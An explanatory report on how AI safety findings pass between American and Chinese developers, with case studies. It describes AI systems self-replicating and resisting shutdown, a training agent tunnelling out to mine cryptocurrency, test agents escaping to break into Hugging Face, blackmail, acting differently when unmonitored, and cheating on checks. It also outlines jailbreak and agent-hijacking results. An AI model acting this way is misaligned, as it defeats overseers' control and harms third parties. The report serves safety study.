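# Sharing AI safety findings between American and Chinese developers

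## What is a safety finding, and how could one travel between an American and a Chinese developer?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before and after release, and occasionally find something alarming. Most developers of the world's most capable models are in the United States or China. They use broadly similar methods, so a hazard found in one company's model may already exist, or soon appear, in a competitor's model in the other country. Whether the competitor learns of it in time depends on company policy, both countries' laws, relations between the two governments, and sometimes whether engineers at the two companies know each other.

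A *safety finding* is evidence about a hazard of an AI system, or about a safeguard, that would give another developer reason to act. An *AI incident* is an event outside testing in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A *warning* is a message about a finding or an incident, sent to someone who could act on it. A company can hold a finding for months without anyone sending a warning.

A finding can give developers in both countries a "reason to act" only if they worry about some of the same things, and there is evidence that they do. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. The documents were collected in April 2024, which is a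 long time ago in this field, and policy documents are weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure. Still, a warning about an unreliable model would make sense to readers in either country.

### The developers and their weights

The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), TikTok's creator ByteDance and the search company Baidu. Most are *frontier developers*, meaning companies or institutes that train models close to the most capable of their time.

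American and Chinese developers differ in what they release. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Anyone may download and run an *open-weight model*, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers. Lim and Wen observed in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026) that top American models are mostly closed and comparable Chinese models are mostly open.

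American developers differ in how open their models are. Anthropic sells closed models, and OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed ones (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Meta released the weights of one model in October 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026) but is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 as a closed model.

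In China, DeepSeek launched its open V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, and Alibaba published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8 the same day, according to Lv's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (2026). Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described it as the world's largest open model. But that same month, Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Z.ai has released both open and closed models. ByteDance opens some models but keeps its best image and video generators closed. Baidu, once committed to closed models, now publishes the weights of some flagships, according to Stanford HAI. The Chinese pattern may not last. The Strategist's *Some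 Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cited a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese officials had met developers privately to discuss restricting foreign access to frontier models.

Open weights change the problem of warning another developer in two ways. First, outsiders can run an open model on their own machines and study it without permission, so an American laboratory may discover a fault in a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek missed. A Chinese researcher studying Claude can at most send it questions through a service that Anthropic controls. Second, nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can repair it on its own servers the day a warning arrives, but a warning about an open model has to come before release to keep faulty copies out of circulation.

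The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Since the strongest open models are largely Chinese, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model might appear in a downloadable Chinese one a few months later. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's index measures general capability, and a particular dangerous ability could appear sooner or not at all.

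### Four kinds of finding

A test may show that a model has a *dangerous capability*, meaning something harmful it could do for a malicious user. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 can exploit security flaws in software. According to the news site Domino Theory, its release prompted the US administration to set up voluntary government testing of new models in June 2026. Such a test result helps another developer predict what its own next model may be able to do.

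*Misbehaviour* is conduct that neither the developer nor the user wanted. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere announced that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test. The model's written reasoning indicated that it would not do so, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) reported that the behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations, that the test environment blocked the connection, and that the cause remained unknown. The attempt counts as a finding because it took place inside a test and nothing got out; it would have been an incident if the model had sent a customer's file from a working office network.

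An *exploitable flaw* is a weakness that lets an attacker make a model act against its developer's intentions. The simplest example is a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to answer requests it normally refuses. If a tester finds a jailbreak that works on models from several companies, each company has a flaw to fix.

The last kind of safety finding is a *safeguard that works*. Stan reported that when Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, it kept data on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws and removed data meant to build attack skills. This description of a method becomes a safety finding once someone shows by measurement that the model got worse at attacking and stayed good at defending, because then another developer has grounds to copy it.

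### Why some findings are harder to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed treatment of this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They were writing about joint research, but most of the dangers they identified also apply to sharing a warning. Cooperation on safety can advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do damage.

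Findings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share without revealing secrets. To test whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, testers need to know what knowledge a weapon-builder lacks, so a full report of the test might be more dangerous than the model. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that such evaluations involve national security information that could leak to the other party.

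A report of an exploitable flaw is also a set of instructions for exploiting it. Until every affected developer has fixed the flaw, anyone who has the report can use those instructions. This includes the company that receives the warning, which may be able to use the same method against the sender's model.

Some safeguards also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models both better behaved and more capable. A government that believes its own companies are ahead may not want them to share such a technique. Sharing a safeguard that only limits a model, such as a better way to cut off its network access, carries less risk of making a competitor's models more capable.

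Misbehaviour is usually the least security-sensitive of the four, since an attacker learns little from "our model hid its errors from us". The obstacle to sharing it is more often commercial. Admitting it can frighten customers and draw in regulators, and explaining how it arose may reveal how the company trains its models.

A developer can make almost any finding safer to share by leaving out details. It can report that a model passed a threshold without including the test questions, or describe a jailbreak in outline without giving the exact wording. However, this leaves the recipient with less to check.

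### Seven steps

A warning does good only if someone notices the hazard, one developer decides to tell the other, the law permits it, a channel exists, the right person reads the message and believes it, and the receiving developer acts on it.

A hypothetical case shows how each of them can fail. Company A, in California, trains a coding agent, a model that carries out software tasks on its own. The company rewards the agent whenever its code passes automatic checks within a time limit. On long jobs, the agent has learnt to switch off the log that records its actions, because logging slows the work and reduces its reward. The fix is to move the log out of the agent's reach and repeat part of the training. Company B, in Hangzhou, trains its own agent similarly and plans to publish the weights in six weeks.

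1. *Someone notices.* Company A's testers try only short jobs, on which the agent leaves the log alone. They see nothing, so there is nothing to tell.
2. *The company decides to tell.* The testers do see it, but managers repair their own model and keep quiet. A launch is near, and they see no reason to spare a competitor the same expensive mistake.
3. *The law permits it.* Managers agree to tell. The company's lawyers cannot rule out that the training details fall under export controls, the laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or parties. They ask for official advice, and the six weeks run out.
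4. *A channel exists.* The lawyers give their consent. But Company A has no agreed contact at Company B, and the two belong to no common body that could pass a message on.
5. *The right person reads it.* Someone at Company A finds an address on Company B's website and writes to it. The message, in English, lands with the sales department, which takes it for marketing.
6. *That person believes it.* The message does reach the engineer in charge of training. She suspects a trick to delay a rival's release, and she cannot check the claim because Company A's lawyers removed the details that would let her reproduce it.
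7. *The developer acts.* She reproduces the fault anyway. Her superiors have promised customers a date, retraining would take a month, and they publish the weights as planned.

If each of the seven steps had a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, a warning would get through all of them about 48 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, the figure falls to about 21 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates and the steps are not independent. For example, Company A's caution at the third step caused the trouble at the sixth, whereas a long acquaintance between two engineers would provide both a channel and a trusted reader. Delays also add up, so a warning may pass every step and still arrive after the weights are public.

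### Telling everyone or telling one company

Company A could avoid some of these obstacles by publishing. A public report requires no contact at Company B and reaches developers that Company A has never heard of. Independent researchers can repeat the experiment, which makes the result easier for a suspicious competitor to accept. But attackers read the report too, so a careful author leaves out whatever would help them. A paper can also take weeks or months to write and get approved, and the right person at Company B may still miss it among the thousands that appear.

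A private warning can be faster and more detailed than publication. An engineer who knows whom to call can describe the fault the same afternoon and send the logs, the test and the repair. But other companies learn nothing, and the receiver can quietly ignore the warning. Computer security researchers often combine the two methods by telling the maker of a faulty program first, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. This works well for closed models, but for open-weight models it works only before release, because a repaired version does not replace the copies people already have.

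### Six routes

Contact between the two countries is uneven. Bucknall and colleagues noted that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, while cooperation on AI between the two governments has been much more limited. A finding could cross by any of six routes:

- Publication: a developer or researcher puts the finding in a paper, a safety report or a blog post, and the other side reads it.
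- Outside evaluation: someone other than the developer, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, tests a model and reports the result.
- Government channel: one government tells the other, for instance over the incident channel, the direct line for reporting serious AI incidents that the two agreed in September 2026 to set up, and the receiving government informs its developers.
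- Industry body: companies pass findings through an association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American developers founded, or the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute.
- Scientists' meeting: researchers describe what they have found at a Track II dialogue, a series of regular talks between non-officials of two countries on matters of state.
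- Personal contact: a researcher tells a former colleague, classmate or co-author who now works for a developer in the other country.

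## Which alarming results have already crossed between the two countries?

Since late 2024, several alarming results have crossed in both directions between the United States and China. All of them spread through publication, and no developer is known to have privately warned a counterpart in the other country. Readers abroad noticed one finding within two days but overlooked another for more than two months. It is much harder to tell whether any developer acted on what it read.

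### Fudan University's self-replication tests

An AI system replicates itself when it makes a working copy that no longer depends on the original. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rank this among the most serious risks because people might be unable to shut down a system that keeps making copies. By late 2024, OpenAI and Google had tested their leading models and reported the lowest level of risk.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a different conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both weaker than the models OpenAI and Google had examined. They needed models with open weights because a copy of an agent that runs on a closed model still depends on the developer's server. They gave each model a *scaffold*, software that lets a model plan, run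 commands on a computer and read the results. They then told it to replicate itself on the same machine, without explaining how or helping. Neither model ever refused. Llama produced a separate, running copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Qwen did so in nine.

The published log of one successful trial is dated 7 November 2024, so the team had its result at least a month before the paper appeared. The paper cites web pages accessed on 9 December. By 11 December, English-speaking readers were arguing about it in a forum thread with the same title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). In the trade press, eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) followed on 27 January.

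The forum readers mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. One said it was no surprise that the models could copy their weights to another place and start them up. Another argued that people could still easily shut such a system down, and that the experiment showed no ability to self-improve. These are fair criticisms of the claim that the models had crossed a "red line". The agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights, and the log includes a reminder to the model never to give up. In a demonstration of shutdown avoidance, the researchers added the code that instructed the agent to copy itself when a shutdown signal arrived. But the critics did not address the fact that the models never refused. Meta and Alibaba could have tried to correct this through training, as the Fudan team urged developers to do.

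A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models on a harder version of the task in March 2025, including nine from Microsoft, Google and Meta. Each agent had to gain access to a separate device, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent as model size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. In some trials of another scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

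The Fudan team published its scaffold and test procedure, and complained that OpenAI and Google had described theirs in too little detail for others to reproduce. American developers could therefore check Fudan's alarming result more easily than Chinese researchers could check the reassuring results from OpenAI and Google.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested for this ability. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues gave five advanced models 201 tasks that involved obtaining resources, extracting weights, copying themselves onto other computers and persisting there. These tasks cover much of what the forum readers found missing from the first Fudan study, although it is unclear whether Fudan's work influenced the British test. No American developer is known to have changed a model because of either Fudan study.

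### ROME's unauthorised actions

Researchers in the Fudan tests usually asked for the behaviour they were looking for, but *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team's technical paper about training a coding agent called ROME, describes behaviour nobody had asked for. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's training servers. The team suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the alarms recurred over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alarms with their own records and found that each burst of suspicious traffic coincided with an agent running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either.

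The team responded by building training examples with hidden security traps, along with demonstrations of how to complete the tasks safely. It did not say when the events happened.

The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in January. It drew wide attention only in early March 2026, after Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) on 7 March. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has the same date. That entry draws on a news article, so in this case the monitor could not have alerted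 anyone before the press did.

The paper was in English, so language did not cause the delay. The passage was in a section on training data, and nothing in the paper's title suggested a safety problem. The Fudan paper's title had stated its alarming claim, and readers found it within days.

The team blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. But the passage is about producing training examples, and the team had used stronger models, including Claude and a larger Qwen, to produce some of those. So it is unclear which model was running when the alarms went off. If it was Claude, Anthropic had a direct interest in seeing the logs. Neither Anthropic nor any other American developer is known to have asked for them, and The Block received no immediate reply from Alibaba.

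### American deception tests, repeated in Shanghai

American developers and researchers have published many results on models that deceive people or protect themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Two months later, a Chinese institute published a large set of tests for related behaviour, some taken directly from American work.

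Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains its own InternLM models, evaluated 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025): nine American, eight Chinese and one French. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. They followed a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Under this framework, a model in the green zone is fit for routine release with monitoring. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or release. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

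The laboratory's experiments covered honesty but not blackmail. To measure honesty, it reran a test called MASK, using code published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. MASK first asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. The honesty score is the share of usable cases in which the two answers agree. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 93.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 came last with 45.2 per cent. A state-backed Chinese institute thus published results from an American test showing that an American model was far more honest than a prominent Chinese one.

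A further experiment tested whether models behave better when they believe they are being watched. The laboratory told each model that its purpose was to become more capable and that safety training might hold it back. It then tried to persuade the model to give harmful answers, sometimes saying that it was monitoring the replies and sometimes that it was not. In multi-turn conversations, DeepSeek-R1 gave in 13 per cent of the time when told it was monitored and 35 per cent when told it was not. Most models showed no such pattern, and GPT-4o gave in less often when told it was not monitored. Because the experiment pushes models towards misconduct, the size of R1's gap is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the contrast with other models would give DeepSeek a reason to investigate.

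The self-replication test found that an Anthropic model copied itself against instructions. Each agent ran an overloaded online service and could relieve the load by launching copies of itself. In the standard version, three Qwen configurations made more copies than the task required in all ten trials, while two Claude models never did. When the laboratory forbade the agents to use any of the computer cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten trials. The laboratory called this conservative because the number of copies stayed low, but the model broke an explicit instruction every time. The result is less damning because the ban conflicted with the order to keep the service healthy. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials under the ban and in three when the researchers added a threat of shutdown.

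The laboratory has kept testing American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the report in February 2026 with 13 newer models, five of them American. One was a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025, less than two months before testing ended on 31 January. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was bad. They also tested a training method that made a model up to 62 per cent less susceptible to manipulation, as measured by shifts in its opinions, without reducing its general capabilities. Explicit safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection.

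American deception research therefore reached at least one Chinese institute that trains models, within months and in enough detail for the institute to repeat the work. It is unknown whether this changed anything at DeepSeek or Alibaba, or whether Anthropic looked into the result for Claude Sonnet 4.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and datasets. The Record reported that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials but no tampering with public models.

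The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. So outsiders, including Chinese developers, learned of the attack a week after it began and learned its source five days later. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were still demanding details on 24 July, when OpenAI promised a public technical report.

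OpenAI said its security team had spotted the unusual traffic. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited a Reuters report that the company had not known what happened until Hugging Face published. If Reuters was right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time because it had not noticed the escape.

There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage of an internal system in early July. Other developers training similar agents could have used that information before the intrusion, but they got it weeks afterwards.

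Hugging Face also had indirect help from China. Its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The team then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which Notes by Lex (2026) identifies as GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face said only that it had used the model to reconstruct the attack, though some accounts described a Chinese model defending an American company. The case shows that a company can use an open-weight model from the other country without contacting its developer, and Z.ai did not need to know about the incident.

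### Early access to Mythos's findings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

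Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software by 22 May. The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*, named seven partners, all American: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. No Chinese organisation is known to have had early access.

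Chinese companies could still benefit indirectly. Anthropic also scanned thousands of open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, and a repaired version protects any bank that installs it, whether in Shanghai or New York. But attackers can work out the original flaw from a published repair and attack whoever has not yet updated. BISI expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase. Glasswing partners could use the model to look for such flaws in their own systems before a repair was published, while Chinese companies had to wait for the repair.

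The other finding, that a model could do this at all, reached China as soon as Anthropic announced it. When Anthropic widened the programme, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A Chinese security firm soon claimed that it could find flaws on a scale approaching that of Mythos, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The firm sells security products, which gives it a motive to make such a claim.

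One Chinese model developer, Alibaba, may have responded to the Mythos announcement. It filtered Qwen4-Max's training data and kept the weights closed, which would make sense if it had taken the announcement seriously, but it may have had other reasons, including commercial ones for keeping the weights closed.

| Result and origin | Discovered | Published | Noticed in the other country | Known response by a developer there |
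|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan's first self-replication study (China) | By 7 November 2024 | December 2024 | By 11 December 2024 | None |
| ROME's unauthorised actions (China) | Date not given | December 2025 | Widely in early March 2026 | None |
| MASK honesty test (US) | Date not given | 2025 | By July 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab reran it on 18 models |
| Hugging Face intrusion (US) | July 2026 | 16 July 2026; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Public from 16 July | None |
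| Mythos's ability to find flaws (US) | By April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Soon after the announcement | None confirmed; Alibaba later removed attack data from Qwen4-Max's training |

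## What happened when Western evaluators published safety failures in DeepSeek and Qwen models?

Western evaluators have repeatedly reported the same weakness in DeepSeek's models since early 2025, which makes the company a good test case for whether published warnings change what a developer does. DeepSeek measured the weakness itself, published the figures and advised others on how to guard against it, but a new DeepSeek model still had the weakness fifteen months after the first warnings.

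### Early tests of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Within two weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried to jailbreak it with 50 harmful prompts. Every attempt succeeded, according to Dyos's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025). In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model was the worst his company had tested at withholding information about biological weapons. He gave few technical details, so DeepSeek could have done little with the remark.

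*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cited the Cisco result the month it was published, along with a similar report from the security company Enkrypt AI, and tested R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, in Chinese. In March, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) qualified that result, finding that the models resisted direct harmful requests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that R1 was riskier than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence of the same difference in April, and showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta. The researchers were not surprised by R1's weakness, since DeepSeek had not given it extensive safety training.

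METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025) and then R1 for dangerous capabilities and found little to worry about. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that R1 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts 35 minutes, roughly the level of the best American models of September 2024. So R1 had no alarming capabilities that other models lacked, but it was much easier to misuse.

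### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The US government's evaluators at CAISI published their own tests of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. They compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

The most serious results concerned *agent hijacking*. CAISI describes this as an attacker hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent will follow them instead of its user's wishes. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI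 Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that, in one scenario, an R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models.

Jailbreaking produced a similar gap. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

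CAISI published these findings alongside others unrelated to safety. DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best American model on almost every benchmark, cost more to use than a comparable American one, and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI carried out the evaluation under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself, however, called the results preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations and said it was not endorsing any developer, according to MeriTalk.

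Lutnick was addressing companies that might buy or download a DeepSeek model. An engineer at DeepSeek could still have learned a good deal from the figures, including which attacks worked and which of the three models resisted them best. But some of the benchmarks were private, so DeepSeek could not have rerun those tests to check whether a fix had worked.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

By then DeepSeek had already published its own safety assessment. On 17 September 2025 *Nature* published its paper on R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which includes a statement on ethics and safety. The DeepSeek team acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that anyone could weaken its protections by training it further.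 They rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its safety as superior when it ran with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a separate filter around the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of the paper, has the jailbreak figures behind that judgement:

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
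|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

These figures agree with what outsiders had found. Without the filter, most jailbreaks worked on R1, and it did much worse than V3. DeepSeek's own tests had found the weakness too, so disbelief in the foreign evaluators' results cannot explain why it persisted.

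The foreign tests may have prompted DeepSeek to run its own, and the timing fits, but peer review is a more direct explanation. The paper that DeepSeek posted with R1 in January had no such safety report. DeepSeek's tests included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February, so DeepSeek must have done at least part of the work after Cisco had published. According to *Nature*'s news report on the paper, the team added information about R1's safety in response to reviewers' comments. The reviewers may have asked because they had read about the jailbreaks, or simply because a paper about a widely used model ought to discuss safety. CAISI's evaluation came 13 days too late to have been a cause.

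Peer review therefore led DeepSeek to make a disclosure that a foreign company's press coverage alone is not known to have produced. The success was modest because the reviewers examined DeepSeek's own tests of its model, eight months after the model became publicly available to download. A researcher in AI governance argued for independent audits of such work in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*.

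As a remedy, DeepSeek advised anyone offering a service based on an open model to add a filter like its own. This is sound advice, but it doesn't stop users who download the model to misuse it.

DeepSeek is not known to have replied publicly to Cisco or CAISI. Ticong reported that Huawei had worked with Zhejiang University to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 meant to be safer, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats.

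### Did later DeepSeek models improve?

If the warnings had worked, later models should do better on the same tests. Few evaluators have repeated a test across versions, and the results so far are discouraging.

R1-0528 came out in May 2025, four months after Cisco's test. CAISI found it the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which might mean that DeepSeek had strengthened it, though a jailbreak still worked on it 94 per cent of the time. V3.1, released in August, was less secure than R1-0528, which one would not expect if DeepSeek were working steadily to close a known gap.

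METR's tests allow a second comparison, this time of misbehaviour. In June 2025 METR reported on four DeepSeek and two Qwen models, having run each one 1,048 times on software and research tasks. It counted attempts to cheat, such as altering the code that checks the answers after being told not to. R1 made 2 attempts and R1-0528 made 15, while V3 made 10 and its March update made 6. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and they can't show whether DeepSeek responded to METR's report because all four models were released before it.

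The clearest evidence comes from May 2026, when FAR.AI, an American research organisation, tested the version of V4 Pro that was available before the August launch. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, V3.2, and posted on social media, in which the user tells the model that it is in a developers' test mode with no restrictions. The unchanged jailbreak worked on V4 Pro every time for requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. An attacker would need about 15 minutes. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, and the jailbroken model remained nearly as competent as before.

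Here the same attack worked on two successive models, and finding it didn't require a laboratory or a translator. DeepSeek could easily have tried it on V4 Pro before release. The evidence doesn't show whether everyone responsible for the model's safety missed the post, or whether somebody saw it and DeepSeek released the model anyway. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek fixed the problem before the August launch.

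The US government was not emphasizing these safety failures at the time. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May covered capability and cost but included no results for hijacking or jailbreaks.

### Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot

Western evaluators have published less about Qwen's safety, so Alibaba has had less to respond to. METR tested two older Qwen models, both from 2024, which made only five attempts to cheat between them. CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included a Qwen model only in the comparison of political censorship. The most striking foreign finding so far is very recent. In October 2026, Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to contact a server in Beijing.

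Alibaba's main contribution is Qwen3Guard, a family of open models it released in September 2025. They classify users' requests and a model's answers as safe, unsafe or controversial, so that whoever runs a Qwen model can block the dangerous ones. DeepSeek was recommending this kind of filter the same month. Qwen3Guard came out about a week before CAISI's report on DeepSeek, and Alibaba is not known to have built it in response to any foreign finding. Alibaba had enough reason to build a filter anyway, because commercial customers need them and Chinese law requires public AI services to control what their models produce.

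Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a better candidate for a case where a foreign warning worked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded. When the evaluators ran software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the evaluators used a public jailbreak.

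These are the two weaknesses that CAISI had publicised in DeepSeek's models nine months earlier. Z.ai could have trained its model in response to that report, or it could equally have been thinking of customers, who will not trust an agent with their email if a stranger can take it over. Z.ai published no test results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders can see that GLM-5.2 is more robust but cannot tell why. The improvement was also incomplete, since GLM-5.2 never refused when the evaluators gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

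Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a rare case in which evaluators published their findings before the model's weights were due to be released. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when told to. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models did much better.

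The evaluators published their report only a week after the launch, but that still left Moonshot just four days to act before the planned release. That was enough time to postpone the release but probably not to retrain the model. Moonshot is not known to have changed its plans because of the report.

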